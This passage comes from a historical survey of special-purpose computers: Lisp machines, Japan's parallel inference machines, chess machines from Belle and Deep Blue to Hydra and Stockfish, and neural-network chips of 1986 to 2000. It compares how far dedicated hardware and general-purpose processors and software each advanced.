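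Moon expected conventional hardware always to be "a couple of years ahead" because of its larger market. At 52 per cent growth a year, a two-year lead is a factor of 2.3, slightly more than the 2.1-fold speedup that the Lisp design gave on the Boyer benchmark. He argued that the processor was usually less than a quarter of the cost of a system, and that Lisp machines would stay a couple of years ahead in software. Neither point helped Lisp machines once buyers began to compare speeds.

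Lisp machines as recent as the new workstations did much better than the 3600 and could still compete with those workstations. According to GigaMos Systems, its K machine was 2.5 times as fast as the Sun 4/260 on TAK and 1.9 times as fast on Boyer, though it was slower on TRAVERSE and TRIANG, and its compiler was unfinished. Integrated Inference Machines entered the market in 1986. Ragharan and Galant timed its machine at 6.0 seconds on Boyer, the same as the Sun-4, and at 80 seconds on undeclared Linpack, nearly five times as fast as the Sun. Neither company lasted, and by 1991 only Symbolics was still trying to sell Lisp workstations.

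### Prices, sales and bankruptcies

LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. By the end of 1983 it had sold 23, all built by hand. Symbolics made between 1,000 and 2,000 of its 3600 model. By Phillips's figures, Symbolics had 58 per cent of the market in 1986, LMI 13, Texas Instruments 12 and Xerox 9. Phillips also reports that the price of the Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Withington gives prices from $150,000 for the first machines down to $10,000 for a board that plugged into an Apple Macintosh.

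LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, after raising about $40 million from investors. Graylin and colleagues report that Symbolics's product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its service income doubled to $25.5 million, but the increase offset less than a third of the drop. Xerox spun off its Lisp business in 1988 and closed it in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

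Withington, who worked at Symbolics, emphasized that the market was too small for Lisp machine makers to afford the newest manufacturing, so they always lagged by a few generations. In 1991 he still maintained that Lisp machines matched or beat the latest RISC systems on Lisp benchmarks and, more often, on large Lisp applications. He had an interest in saying so, but the NASA results make his claim believable for undeclared programs.

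Weinreb gives more weight to software and to customers. New compiling techniques produced Lisp systems for ordinary hardware that were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Unix, an operating system that ran on many makes of workstation, came with a growing body of programs that Symbolics machines could not use. Symbolics was at the greatest disadvantage when customers wanted to deliver a product, because a company might write an expert system on a Lisp machine, but its own customers then needed Lisp machines to run it. According to Weinreb, ICAD, which made computer-aided design software, was the only company that ever sold a product for Symbolics machines alone.

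Symbolics recognized the need for a cheap machine that could run finished Lisp programs. Graylin and colleagues describe a project with Intel to build one, which the company's board cancelled in the mid-1980s to save money. They also report that many customers wanted Symbolics' software without the hardware but could not buy it separately.

The end of the AI boom probably turned the Lisp machine makers' decline into a collapse, but the decline had begun earlier. Sales had depended heavily on the promise of expert systems and on research money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Weinreb dates the backlash against AI to around 1988, but by then LMI was already bankrupt and Symbolics's product sales had fallen by 19 per cent.

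People who have written about Symbolics also blame its managers. The company signed ten-year leases on buildings it did not need, spent twice the industry average on research, and designed its own monitors. These mistakes cannot explain why Texas Instruments and Xerox, which were large and well funded, also gave up on Lisp machines. The causes common to all three companies were a small market, faster general-purpose chips, and customers' need for machines that ran other software. A better-run Symbolics might have survived as a software company.

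By 1999, a DEC Alpha, a fast general-purpose processor, could run the whole Symbolics software environment through a program that imitated the Symbolics hardware. According to Phillips, it ran at about the speed of the fastest Symbolics chips. Imitating one processor on another is usually slow, so the Alpha caught up through faster hardware, without any help from better Lisp compilers.

### Japan's parallel inference machines

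Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme that began work in 1982, used a different language from the Lisp machines and many processors. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that its planners expected future computers to mostly draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and they chose logic programming as the basis for everything else. A logic program consists of facts, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob", and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". To answer a question, the computer looks for facts and rules that match it. Each such step is a logical inference, and engineers rated the machines in inferences per second.

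The project's first workstation was a personal machine for writing software. In their 1983 description of the design, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues expected it to perform 20,000 to 30,000 inferences per second. The project's main product was a set of five parallel inference machines (PIMs), which ran a language called KL1. The largest, PIM/p, could have 512 processors in 64 clusters, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. Like the Lisp machines, the PIMs had tags and special instructions for their language's most common operations.

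*What is PIM?* gives the speed of one PIM/p processor as 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second on append, a tiny program that joins two lists. A reduction is KL1's version of an inference. The paper gives about 250 million reductions per second for the full machine of 512 processors. That is 488,000 per processor, in the middle of the single-processor range, so the figure assumes that the processors lose almost no speed by working together. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, an outside evaluator put a PIM at about 100 million inferences per second. The evaluator thought the project had more than met its original goal, but warned that these might not be quite the same inferences as in the original definition.

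Per processor, the dedicated hardware improved more slowly than ordinary chips. Its speed rose from 20,000–30,000 inferences a second in 1983 to 300,000–600,000 by about 1992. That is a gain of 10 to 30 times, or 29 to 46 per cent a year, if an inference in the early machine's language is comparable to a reduction in KL1. All five PIMs had clock cycles of 50 nanoseconds or longer, while the MIPS workstation in the NASA tests already had a 40-nanosecond cycle.

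The PIMs were experimental machines, built with little regard for cost, and few people outside the project could use one. A follow-on project, from 1993 to 1995, therefore moved KL1 to ordinary computers running Unix. Its KLIC system translated KL1 programs into C, which the local C compiler then turned into machine code. *KLIC version 1* describes KLIC as an efficient way to run programs that had needed special hardware to run well.

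KLIC's improvement was partly portable, because the dedicated machine could use the new compiler too. In *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) ran KLIC's single-processor core on PIM/p alongside the original KL1 system. With many processors, the PIMs also had a dedicated network between clusters, which a C compiler could not supply. KLIC sent its messages through PVM, a general-purpose software package, and Kumon and Hatazawa found that its speed across several computers depended entirely on PVM's speed.

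## Chess machines against chess programs, 1977 to today

Lisp machine makers and their rivals argued over which benchmarks were fair. Chess leaves less room for that argument, because two machines can simply play each other, and both can play people. The results give every player a rating on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

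E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw a half. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent of the points, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 per cent. Garry Kasparov, world champion until 2000, peaked at about 2,850. Ratings from computer tournaments and from human ones don't line up exactly, so small differences between the two mean little.

### Search and evaluation

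A chess program searches by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on down to some depth. It then evaluates each final position, scoring how good it looks, and works backwards, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. Programmers call one move by one side a *ply*.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so 12 plies lead to 35^12, or 3 × 10^18, positions. Alpha-beta search skips most of them. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. Once it finds a reply that would win the program's queen, it can reject that move without checking the other replies. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to search only about 2 × 35^6 positions, or 3.7 billion. Each further ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 6, so a machine has to be about six times faster to search one ply deeper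 in the same time.

### From Belle to Deep Blue

Generating moves and evaluating positions are small jobs that a chess program repeats billions of times, so they suit special circuits. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories began building a chess machine called Belle in 1977. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, by 1980 it had circuits for both jobs and examined 160,000 positions a second. The machine cost $17,000.

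Hitech, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, used 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board. Feng-hsiung Hsu, also at Carnegie Mellon, refined Belle's move generator until it fitted on one chip. His machine Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, which no machine had done before. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the speed of each machine along the way:

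| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose IBM processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. One processor searched the first few plies in software and passed the resulting positions to the other 29. Those searched a few more plies and passed the new positions to their chips, which searched the last four or five.

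The move generator on each Deep Blue chip was an 8-by-8 grid of circuits that worked out all possible moves at once. It then output them one at a time, captures first, starting with low-value pieces that could take valuable ones. A fast evaluation added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for their squares, in a single clock cycle. If that was not accurate enough, a slower evaluation scanned the board column by column for patterns such as pinned pieces and exposed kings. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns. Each extra pattern slows the search in a software program, but Deep Blue's evaluation took the same time however many patterns the team used.

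Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Kasparov, which it won 3.5–2.5. This was only about an eighth of the combined capacity of its 480 chips, because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy on one search. In three minutes it could search 23 billion positions. It searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies and followed forcing lines, such as series of checks, much further.

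BYTE magazine's 1997 article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* gives a speed of 15,000 to 20,000 positions per second for Chessmaster 5000, a leading program for personal computers. Deep Blue searched about 7,000 times as many positions per second, and a single one of its chess chips searched more than 100 times as many, though programs differ in how much work they do per position.

### What the chips could not do

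The chips had adjustable weights but a fixed list of patterns. Deep Thought 2 could not recognise when each side had one bishop, on opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team patched this in software, but that slowed the machine and caused errors where the software search handed over to the hardware. After losing to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, the team replaced the evaluation circuits altogether, which required a new chip.

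The search on the chip was fixed too. It had no transposition table, which stores positions already searched so that a program doesn't search them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. It also lacked null-move pruning, a shortcut that later became standard. Campbell and colleagues left pruning out of the hardware because they had seen too little evidence that it helped. Each chip had a connection for an FPGA that could have added both features and extra evaluation terms, but the team ran out of time to use it. They wrote afterwards that pruning might have improved Deep Blue significantly.

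Greater speed did not always win games. The Deep Blue prototype, also called Deep Thought 2, searched millions of positions a second. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* records that it lost to the PC program Fritz at the 1995 world computer championship, though that was only one game.

IBM broke up Deep Blue after the 1997 match, and there was no rematch. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that a new design on a newer manufacturing process could search about 30 million positions a second on one chip. Such a chip might have let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Dedicated chess chips were far ahead on speed when IBM stopped making them.

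### Hydra

The last strong machine with dedicated chess circuits was Hydra, which Christian Donninger and others developed for the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. It used FPGAs, so its designers could change the circuits. Ordinary Intel processors searched the first plies, and the FPGA cards searched the last three and did all the evaluation. As in Deep Blue, the designers could add chess knowledge without slowing the machine.

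Hydra beat Shredder, a leading PC program, 5.5–2.5 in August 2004. In June 2005 it beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5.5–0.5. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who allowed for the match being only six games long and estimated Hydra's performance rating at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997.

But grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in the same article that Hydra had no clear advantage over software. At a tournament in Bilbao the year before, Hydra had scored 3.5 out of 4 against grandmasters, and Fritz, running on a laptop from a department store, had matched that score.

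Hydra's speed supports Nunn. According to ChessBase's *Michael Adams mauled by a machine* (2005), it had 32 processors with FPGA hardware and searched 200 million positions a second, or about 6 million per processor. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* gives 64 computers, which would mean about 3 million each. *Mark Rubery Chess* (2024) gives a few million positions a second for Deep Fritz, a PC program of the same period. So a processor with a chess card was at most a few times as fast as a good PC, whereas Deep Blue's chip had been more than 100 times as fast. Faster PCs explain most of this change, but an FPGA is also slower than a chip built for the job.

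Rybka, a program by the chess master Vasik Rajlich, came next. In April 2006 Hydra won a "freestyle" tournament, in which people could use any computers they liked, and Rajlich came second with Rybka's help. Later that year Hydra finished last in the same series with 3 points from 9 games, according to a user's comment on the page *Hydra (Computer)*. Human help makes these results harder to interpret, and some people doubted that Hydra was playing at full strength. Donninger himself thought Rybka and another program, Fruit, had started a new school of computer chess, with a calmer style than the school in which he placed Hydra, Fritz and Shredder. Rybka was still winning computer tournaments in 2010.

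### Personal computers and phones

Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in late 2006. It searched a few million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed.

In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a grandmaster tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives its performance rating as 2938, and Wikiwand's *Pocket Fritz* gives 2898. At so high a score, one more draw in place of a win would have lowered either figure by about 100 points, so neither proves that the phone was stronger than Deep Blue. But it clearly played at the level of the best humans, and its usual published speed is under 20,000 positions a second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's.

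Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested software progress more directly, after hearing a grandmaster claim that faster computers explained all the progress in computer chess. Silver ran Komodo 8, that year's best program, on a phone. It played Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, on a desktop computer that ran chess software 50 times as fast. The phone won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and ChessBase, which published the test, also sold Komodo. But if speed had been the main factor, the phone should have lost badly.

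Stockfish 17.1, one of the free programs that now lead computer chess, played at a rating of about 2900 in the test *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025). It searched roughly 100 positions a second, about a millionth of Deep Blue's speed.

### How programs learned to search less

Most of the saving comes from looking at fewer positions. *Null-move pruning* starts from the idea that having a move is nearly always better than passing. Suppose a position already looks too good for White, meaning that Black would have avoided it earlier. The program checks this cheaply:

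1. It lets White pass, so that Black moves twice in a row.
2. It searches Black's replies two or three plies less deeply than usual.
3. If White is still doing too well, it abandons the position, since a real move would presumably have done better still.
4. Otherwise it searches the position normally.

If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a search two plies shallower takes a thirty-sixth as long, so a failed null-move check adds little work. The method gives wrong results in positions where every legal move makes things worse and the player would rather pass. These are mostly endgames, where programs switch it off. Deep Blue's software used null moves only to detect threats that warranted a deeper search.

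*Late-move reductions* rely on the program's ordering of moves. If the likely best moves come first, the thirtieth is probably bad. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest, say, two plies less deeply. If a later move turns out surprisingly well, the program searches it again at full depth. With 35 moves, of which 4 get the full search, the other 31 together take less work than one full search. The total is equivalent to about 5 full searches instead of 35, before any repeat searches, and the program can reduce the work in the same way at deeper levels of the tree.

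Programmers also stopped setting evaluation weights by hand. Deep Blue's team set most of its weights by hand, but tried an automatic method on those for pawns that shelter the king. The team found that its hand-set values were consistently too low and raised them before the 1997 match. A later method uses a large set of positions from finished games, each labelled with the game's result r (1, ½ or 0). It converts the program's evaluation of each position into a predicted result p, then adjusts the weights to minimize the average of (r − p)².

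Programmers test each change by playing the new version against the old. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points, so if a third of the games are draws, it takes about 80,000 games to be fairly sure the gain isn't luck. The Stockfish project runs its tests on volunteers' computers, so faster hardware also helped produce better software.

In principle, chess hardware could use all of these improvements. A new chess chip could have included null-move pruning, and Hydra's designers could have rewritten their circuits to add it. Deep Blue's existing chips could accept new evaluation weights, but the search method built into them could not be changed.

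### How much was hardware and how much software

To separate hardware progress from software progress, hippke (2021) ran an old program on a new machine in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, where it could examine about 90,000 positions per move. On a rented modern server, hippke gave Rebel and Stockfish 13 each enough time to examine about 17.5 million positions per move, almost 200 times as many. Rebel drew 18 of their 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts Stockfish 941 rating points ahead, give or take 63.

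Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at this speed, so Rebel's rating on the new machine was 3630 − 941 = 2689, a gain of 274 points over its rating on the Pentium. The gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one was 1,215 points over about 25 years. Hardware accounted for 23 per cent of it and software for 77 per cent.

The split between hardware and software gains depends on the unit. Each doubling of speed adds fewer Elo points than the last, so a 200-fold hardware speedup looks small in Elo. Software gains can also be measured as speedups, as with the Lisp machines. Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, so the better software was worth an 800-fold speedup. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 56 per cent of the combined gain and hardware for 44 per cent.

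In a second experiment, hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish over that period. With 8 times the computing, the old version gained 189 Elo points, which was half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list but only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing its versions against one another. The old version needed 32 times the computing to match the new one, so the software improvement was equivalent to a 32-fold speedup, compared with 8-fold from hardware. The games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and hippke expected the result to hold for longer ones but had not tested it.

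These figures give a rough date for when PCs should have caught up with Deep Blue. If hardware had kept improving at the 52 per cent a year that CPUs achieved until the early 2000s, it alone would have taken 21 years, until 2018, to close a 7,000-fold gap. The two experiments imply that software added between 31 and 54 per cent a year. With both, PCs would have caught up in 10 to 13 years, between 2007 and 2010, which is close to when they seem to have done so. Matching Deep Blue's raw speed took much longer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that a 2021 desktop processor ran Stockfish 8 at 71 million positions a second, still short of Deep Blue's average.

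### Learned evaluation

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Its large neural network evaluated each position and suggested which moves to examine. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins and 72 draws, though it searched only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It ran on four TPUs, Google's dedicated chips for neural networks. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and was held to one minute per move, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match published in 2018, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

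A dedicated accelerator had again beaten a program running on general-purpose chips, although this accelerator had no chess circuits. It multiplied matrices faster than CPUs, but that became useful in chess only when DeepMind found a way of playing that consisted mostly of matrix multiplication.

Stockfish's programmers replied in 2020 with a much smaller learned evaluation, which computer shogi (Japanese chess) had used first. The design is called NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network. Each input stands for one piece on one square, together with the position of the king. The first layer adds up a column of weights for every piece on the board, up to 30 columns. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program does not add them all up again:

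new sum = old sum − column for knight on f3 + column for knight on e5

An update takes two steps instead of about 30, and only a king move forces a full recalculation. The remaining layers are tiny. The weights are small whole numbers, and a modern CPU's vector instructions can add 16 or more of them at once. A GPU would be little help, since alpha-beta search needs its evaluations one after another and each GPU job takes time to start. Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, avoids much of this delay by sending positions to its GPU in batches.

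Stockfish first played with the new evaluation at the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between programs, in season 19. In 2024 its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation.

### Where the strongest engines run

Stockfish, which runs on CPUs, is the strongest chess program of 2025 and 2026. It beat Leela, which runs on GPUs, in six championship finals in a row, with Leela scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. In the season 27 final, which ended in January 2025, Stockfish won 35 games and lost 18. Leela did not play in the spring 2026 final, where Stockfish beat Reckless, another CPU program, 59–41, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). These scores cannot show which chip is better for chess at the same price, because the two kinds of engine run on different hardware.

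On the fastest hardware, Stockfish now searches more than 500 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's peak of 330 million. The benchmark organisation SPEC includes it as *706.stockfish_r* in its 2026 suite for testing ordinary CPUs.

Chess circuits in the style of Belle and Deep Blue could not have switched to learned evaluation. Deep Blue had 8,150 adjustable parameters, most of them the values of patterns that its designers had wired into the chip. Stockfish's first network had about 10 million weights in its first layer alone and used no hand-made patterns. The chess chip had no circuits for adding columns of those weights or running the layers that follow. A chip with such circuits would be useful for many things besides chess and would look much like the vector unit of a CPU.

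Evaluation methods also change too quickly for a fixed chip design. Deep Blue's first chip took three years to design, while Stockfish went from the eighth version of its network design in early 2024 to the tenth in January 2026 and the sixteenth later that year. The tenth version added information about which pieces threaten which, and this made Stockfish stronger even though each evaluation was slower.

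## Neural-network chips, 1986 to 2000

While Feng-hsiung Hsu was fitting a chess move generator onto one chip, other engineers were designing chips for neural networks. Dedicated neural-network hardware dated back to the Perceptron of 1957, an analogue computer with motors that turned the knobs holding its weights (LeCun, 2019, *Deep Learning Hardware*). Interest in neural networks faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. It returned in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a way to train networks of several layers. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly.

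Engineers measured neural-network computation in *connections*, each of which meant multiplying one input by one weight and adding the product to a running total. Yann LeCun, who joined the neural-chip group at Bell Laboratories in 1988, recalls that workstations typically ran at 10 million floating-point operations a second. That is at most 5 million connections a second, and training a simple network to read handwriting could take weeks. A dedicated chip could compute many connections at once, making it potentially hundreds of times faster. Intel, Siemens, Philips, IBM and Texas Instruments all built neural hardware, as did many start-ups and universities. The blog Computer Architecture Today lists 17 machines from the period, in addition to those in a 1988 table.

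### Multiplying with electric currents

A resistor can multiply because the current through it equals the voltage across it times its conductance. If several resistors feed the same wire, their currents add up. A grid of resistors can therefore compute many dot products in one step without digital multipliers or adders.

The Bell Labs group built such a grid in 1986, with 144 resistors in a square 6 micrometres wide. But its weights were fixed, and the amplifiers and signal converters around it would have cancelled the benefit of such small resistors.

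Intel's ETANN (electrically trainable analog neural network), announced in 1989, stored each of its 10,240 adjustable weights as a charge inside a transistor, much as some memory chips keep data without power. Each of its 64 neurons was a circuit that computed one dot product and passed the result through a simple curve. WikiChip describes it as the first commercial analogue neural processor. Mark Holler, who worked on ETANN at Intel, gives its speed as 2 billion connections a second, its accuracy as 6 bits and its price as $940 in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, a review of nine chips. He explains that training also compensated for variations in the analogue circuits, so weights trained on one chip would presumably have fitted another less well.

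ETANN could run through all its weights 195,000 times a second, which Holler thought was far too fast for the number of weights it had. He estimated that a synapse in the brain handles about 100 signals a second, and suggested a similar ratio of speed to memory for chips that process speech, vision and handwriting. An ordinary computer managed about one operation per second for each word of its memory. Holler wanted a machine with 10 million weights that could compute 1 billion connections a second. His rule rests on a loose argument about how errors build up in the brain, but he was right that the chips had too little memory. He noted that none of the nine had yet proved useful in a real application.

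Bell Labs built its ANNA chip for one application, reading handwritten characters. LeCun had developed the convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to look for the same pattern everywhere. ANNA had 4,096 weights, stored on capacitors that had to be refreshed from external memory, and special registers that moved the image past the filters without fetching it again. It multiplied in analogue circuits, but its inputs and outputs were digital. It read postcode digits about as accurately as a workstation, and LeCun puts its speed at about 500 times that of the best workstations.

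That lead looks too large. ANNA's peak speed was 4 billion connections a second, but it took about a millisecond to run a network with 130,000 connections, so it worked at about 3 per cent of that speed. A workstation doing 10 million operations a second would need 26 milliseconds for the same network. Even if real programs reached only a quarter of the workstation's speed, ANNA would have been about 100 times faster.

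### Sixty-four processors on one chip

Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, took a digital approach. Its CNAPS chip had 64 simple processors, each with a multiplier, an adder and 4 kilobytes of memory. All 64 carried out the same instruction at the same moment on their own data. Dan Hammerstrom, the company's founder, explained the design in the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995). To run one layer of a network, the chip works as follows:

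1. Each processor holds the weights of one neuron, or of several.
2. A controller broadcasts the first input to every processor.
3. Each processor multiplies that input by its own weight and adds the product to its total.
4. The controller broadcasts the next input, and so on through the list.
5. Each processor looks up its total in a stored table to apply the neuron's curve, and the results become the inputs of the next layer.

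A network with 256 inputs, 128 neurons in the middle and 64 outputs takes 256 + 128 + 64 = 448 steps on two CNAPS chips. Hammerstrom counted 73,792 steps for a single processor and concluded that CNAPS was about 600 times as fast as a workstation that takes four clock cycles per connection. But the network has only 40,960 connections, so the ratio is about 370 if the clock rates are equal.

Adaptive Solutions' chip was more than 2.5 centimetres on a side, and a chip that large nearly always has some faulty circuits. The company therefore put 80 processors on each chip and used 64 of them, which Hammerstrom estimated doubled the performance for the money. He thought analogue chips were hard to make work across a range of temperatures and voltages. They also usually had one algorithm wired in, while researchers were still changing their algorithms.

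### Pumping data through a grid

Siemens had its SYNAPSE-1 running by autumn 1992. It was a *systolic array*, a name that compares the flow of data to the heart pumping blood. In a row of four multipliers that each hold one weight, the first multiplies its input by its weight and passes the product to the second, which adds its own product and passes the sum on. The fourth outputs the complete sum. Each multiplier starts on the next sum as soon as it has passed one on, so once the row is full, it produces a finished result at every step.

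Each of the machine's eight chips had 16 multipliers running at 40 megahertz, for a total of 5 billion connections a second at 16-bit precision. Ordinary memory chips held 128 megabytes, enough for 64 million weights. That is about 80 connections a second per weight, close to Holler's target.

The drawback was the path from memory to the multipliers, which carried 1.28 gigabytes, or 640 million weights, a second. To keep its multipliers busy, the machine had to use each weight eight times, which it did by processing several input patterns at once. Processing one pattern at a time, as in training that updates the weights after every example, limited it to at most an eighth of its peak speed. Boral and DeWitt had found the same kind of limit in database machines, whose processors waited for the disk.

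Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, who had a competing chip, describe SYNAPSE-1 in *SPERT-II* as complex and expensive because it needed several boards of supporting circuits that programmers had to coordinate. They acknowledge that the Siemens chip might be faster than theirs for some applications. MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, used a grid of up to 40 by 40 processors that worked through each number bit by bit.

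### Why the peak speeds misled

The advertised speeds were often for very low-precision arithmetic. According to *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991), CNAPS could reach 12.8 billion connections a second when it multiplied single bits, but only 0.8 billion with 16-bit numbers. A Bell Labs chip with 32,000 connections had the highest speed in Holler's review, 80 billion a second, but it accepted only binary inputs. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) gives over 100 billion for what appears to be the same chip, and LeCun gives 320 billion for Net32K, a chip with the same numbers of neurons and weights.

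Training a network needs more precision than running a finished one, because training changes the weights in many small steps. If 6-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart, and a correction of 0.001 rounds to zero. With 16 bits, the gap is about 0.00003. Wawrzynek and colleagues found that 16-bit weights and 8-bit neuron outputs trained about as well as floating-point numbers. ANNA, with 6-bit weights and 3-bit outputs, was suited only to running networks that a workstation had already trained.

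Moving data also took time. Adaptive Solutions sold a CNAPS card that sped up Adobe Photoshop. Applying a 7-by-7 filter to an 18-megabyte picture takes about 880 million multiplications, which the chip could do in half a second at its peak speed. The card took 7 seconds, including the time to move the picture to and from the card, while a Power Macintosh took 89 seconds.

The largest loss came from work that the chip did not do at all. If a chip runs a fraction f of a job s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

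S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law says that the part of a job a chip does not accelerate limits how much faster the whole job can run. Hammerstrom compared a chip that runs 80 per cent of a job 20 times faster with one that runs 20 per cent of it 1,000 times faster. The first speeds up the whole job 4.2 times and the second only 1.25 times.

Researchers in Berkeley ran into this limit with speech recognition. They had planned a specialised machine, but found that their programs spent much of their time preparing the sound and choosing the most likely words, which neural hardware could not speed up. UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) calls this "Amdahl's Law for Neurocomputing". The algorithms also changed faster than the hardware. According to *Accelerating AI* (McLellan, 2018), Krste Asanović, then a Berkeley graduate student, was working on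 a custom design when the speech researchers switched to a new kind of network that needed different chips.

The group responded by building T0, an ordinary processor with an added unit that did eight multiplications at a time. T0 was mounted on SPERT-II, a board that plugged into a workstation. In 1995 Wawrzynek and colleagues compared SPERT-II with two workstations running carefully hand-optimised code. The SPERT-II row and two others in the table below come from that comparison. The workstation peaks assume two floating-point operations per connection.

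| Machine | Year | Bits (input × weight) | Peak, million connections per second | Measured on a whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN | 1989 | 6 × 6 | 2,000 | – |
| CNAPS, one chip | 1991 | 16 × 16 | 800 | – |
| ANNA | early 1990s | 3 × 6 | 4,000 | 130 |
| SYNAPSE-1, eight chips | 1992 | 16 × 16 | 5,000 | – |
| SPERT-II | 1995 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 181–276 |
| Typical workstation | early 1990s | floating point | 5 | – |
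| Sun SPARCstation-20 | 1995 | floating point | 30 | 11–18 |
| IBM RS/6000-590 | 1995 | floating point | 133 | 43–45 |

SPERT-II had the lowest peak speed of the dedicated machines, but it ran a large speech network at 86 per cent of that peak. This was about twice ANNA's measured speed, at much higher precision. SPERT-II was four to six times as fast as the IBM workstation when running a network and three to five times as fast when training one. On small networks, the three machines were about equally fast.

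### Why the chips disappeared

In 2000 the computer scientist Amos Omondi published a paper titled *Neurocomputers: A Dead End?* Clark Lindsey, who surveyed the field, writes in his online course *Neural Networks in Hardware* that dedicated hardware had "only modest commercial success". The usual explanation, which he also gives, is that ordinary computers had improved enough for neural networks to succeed as software.

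Faster CPUs are a good explanation for why some chips were overtaken, but not all. Four CNAPS chips trained a network almost 1,000 times as fast as a Sun SPARCstation 2, and one chip could do 183 million weight updates a second, about 180 times the Sun's speed. At the 52 per cent a year that CPUs were then gaining, they would have taken 12 years to erase the single chip's lead. Customers saw a smaller lead. Hammerstrom put the Photoshop card at 3 to 10 times the speed of a Power Macintosh, which CPUs would have matched in 2.6 to 5.5 years. SPERT-II's training lead over the IBM machine would have lasted three or four years.

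Makers of ordinary processors also adopted the accelerators' methods. In 1997 Intel began selling Pentium processors with MMX, instructions that did arithmetic on several small whole numbers at once. Intel intended them for video and sound, but they suited neural networks too, and they came with a processor that people were buying anyway.

ANNA lost its lead even sooner. According to LeCun, FPGAs using unusual number formats matched its speed on convolutional networks after only two years. Both ANNA and Net32K came close to commercial use for reading envelopes and cheques, but Bell Labs dropped them for software on digital signal processors, programmable chips made mainly for sound and telephone signals. LeCun concluded that unusual designs are hard to bring to market and that the speed of the whole system matters much more than raw speed.

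Many researchers also turned to other methods, notably support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Cadence, a chip-design software company, quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as writing that machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" neural networks by the late 1990s. The chip makers lost customers as a result, but the change of algorithm did not make every chip useless. A support vector machine typically classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples, often through dot products, which a programmable chip like CNAPS could have calculated. The move away from neural networks also does not explain why Bell Labs dropped ANNA, because the group's networks were a commercial success. By the late 1990s they read between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States, without a neural chip.

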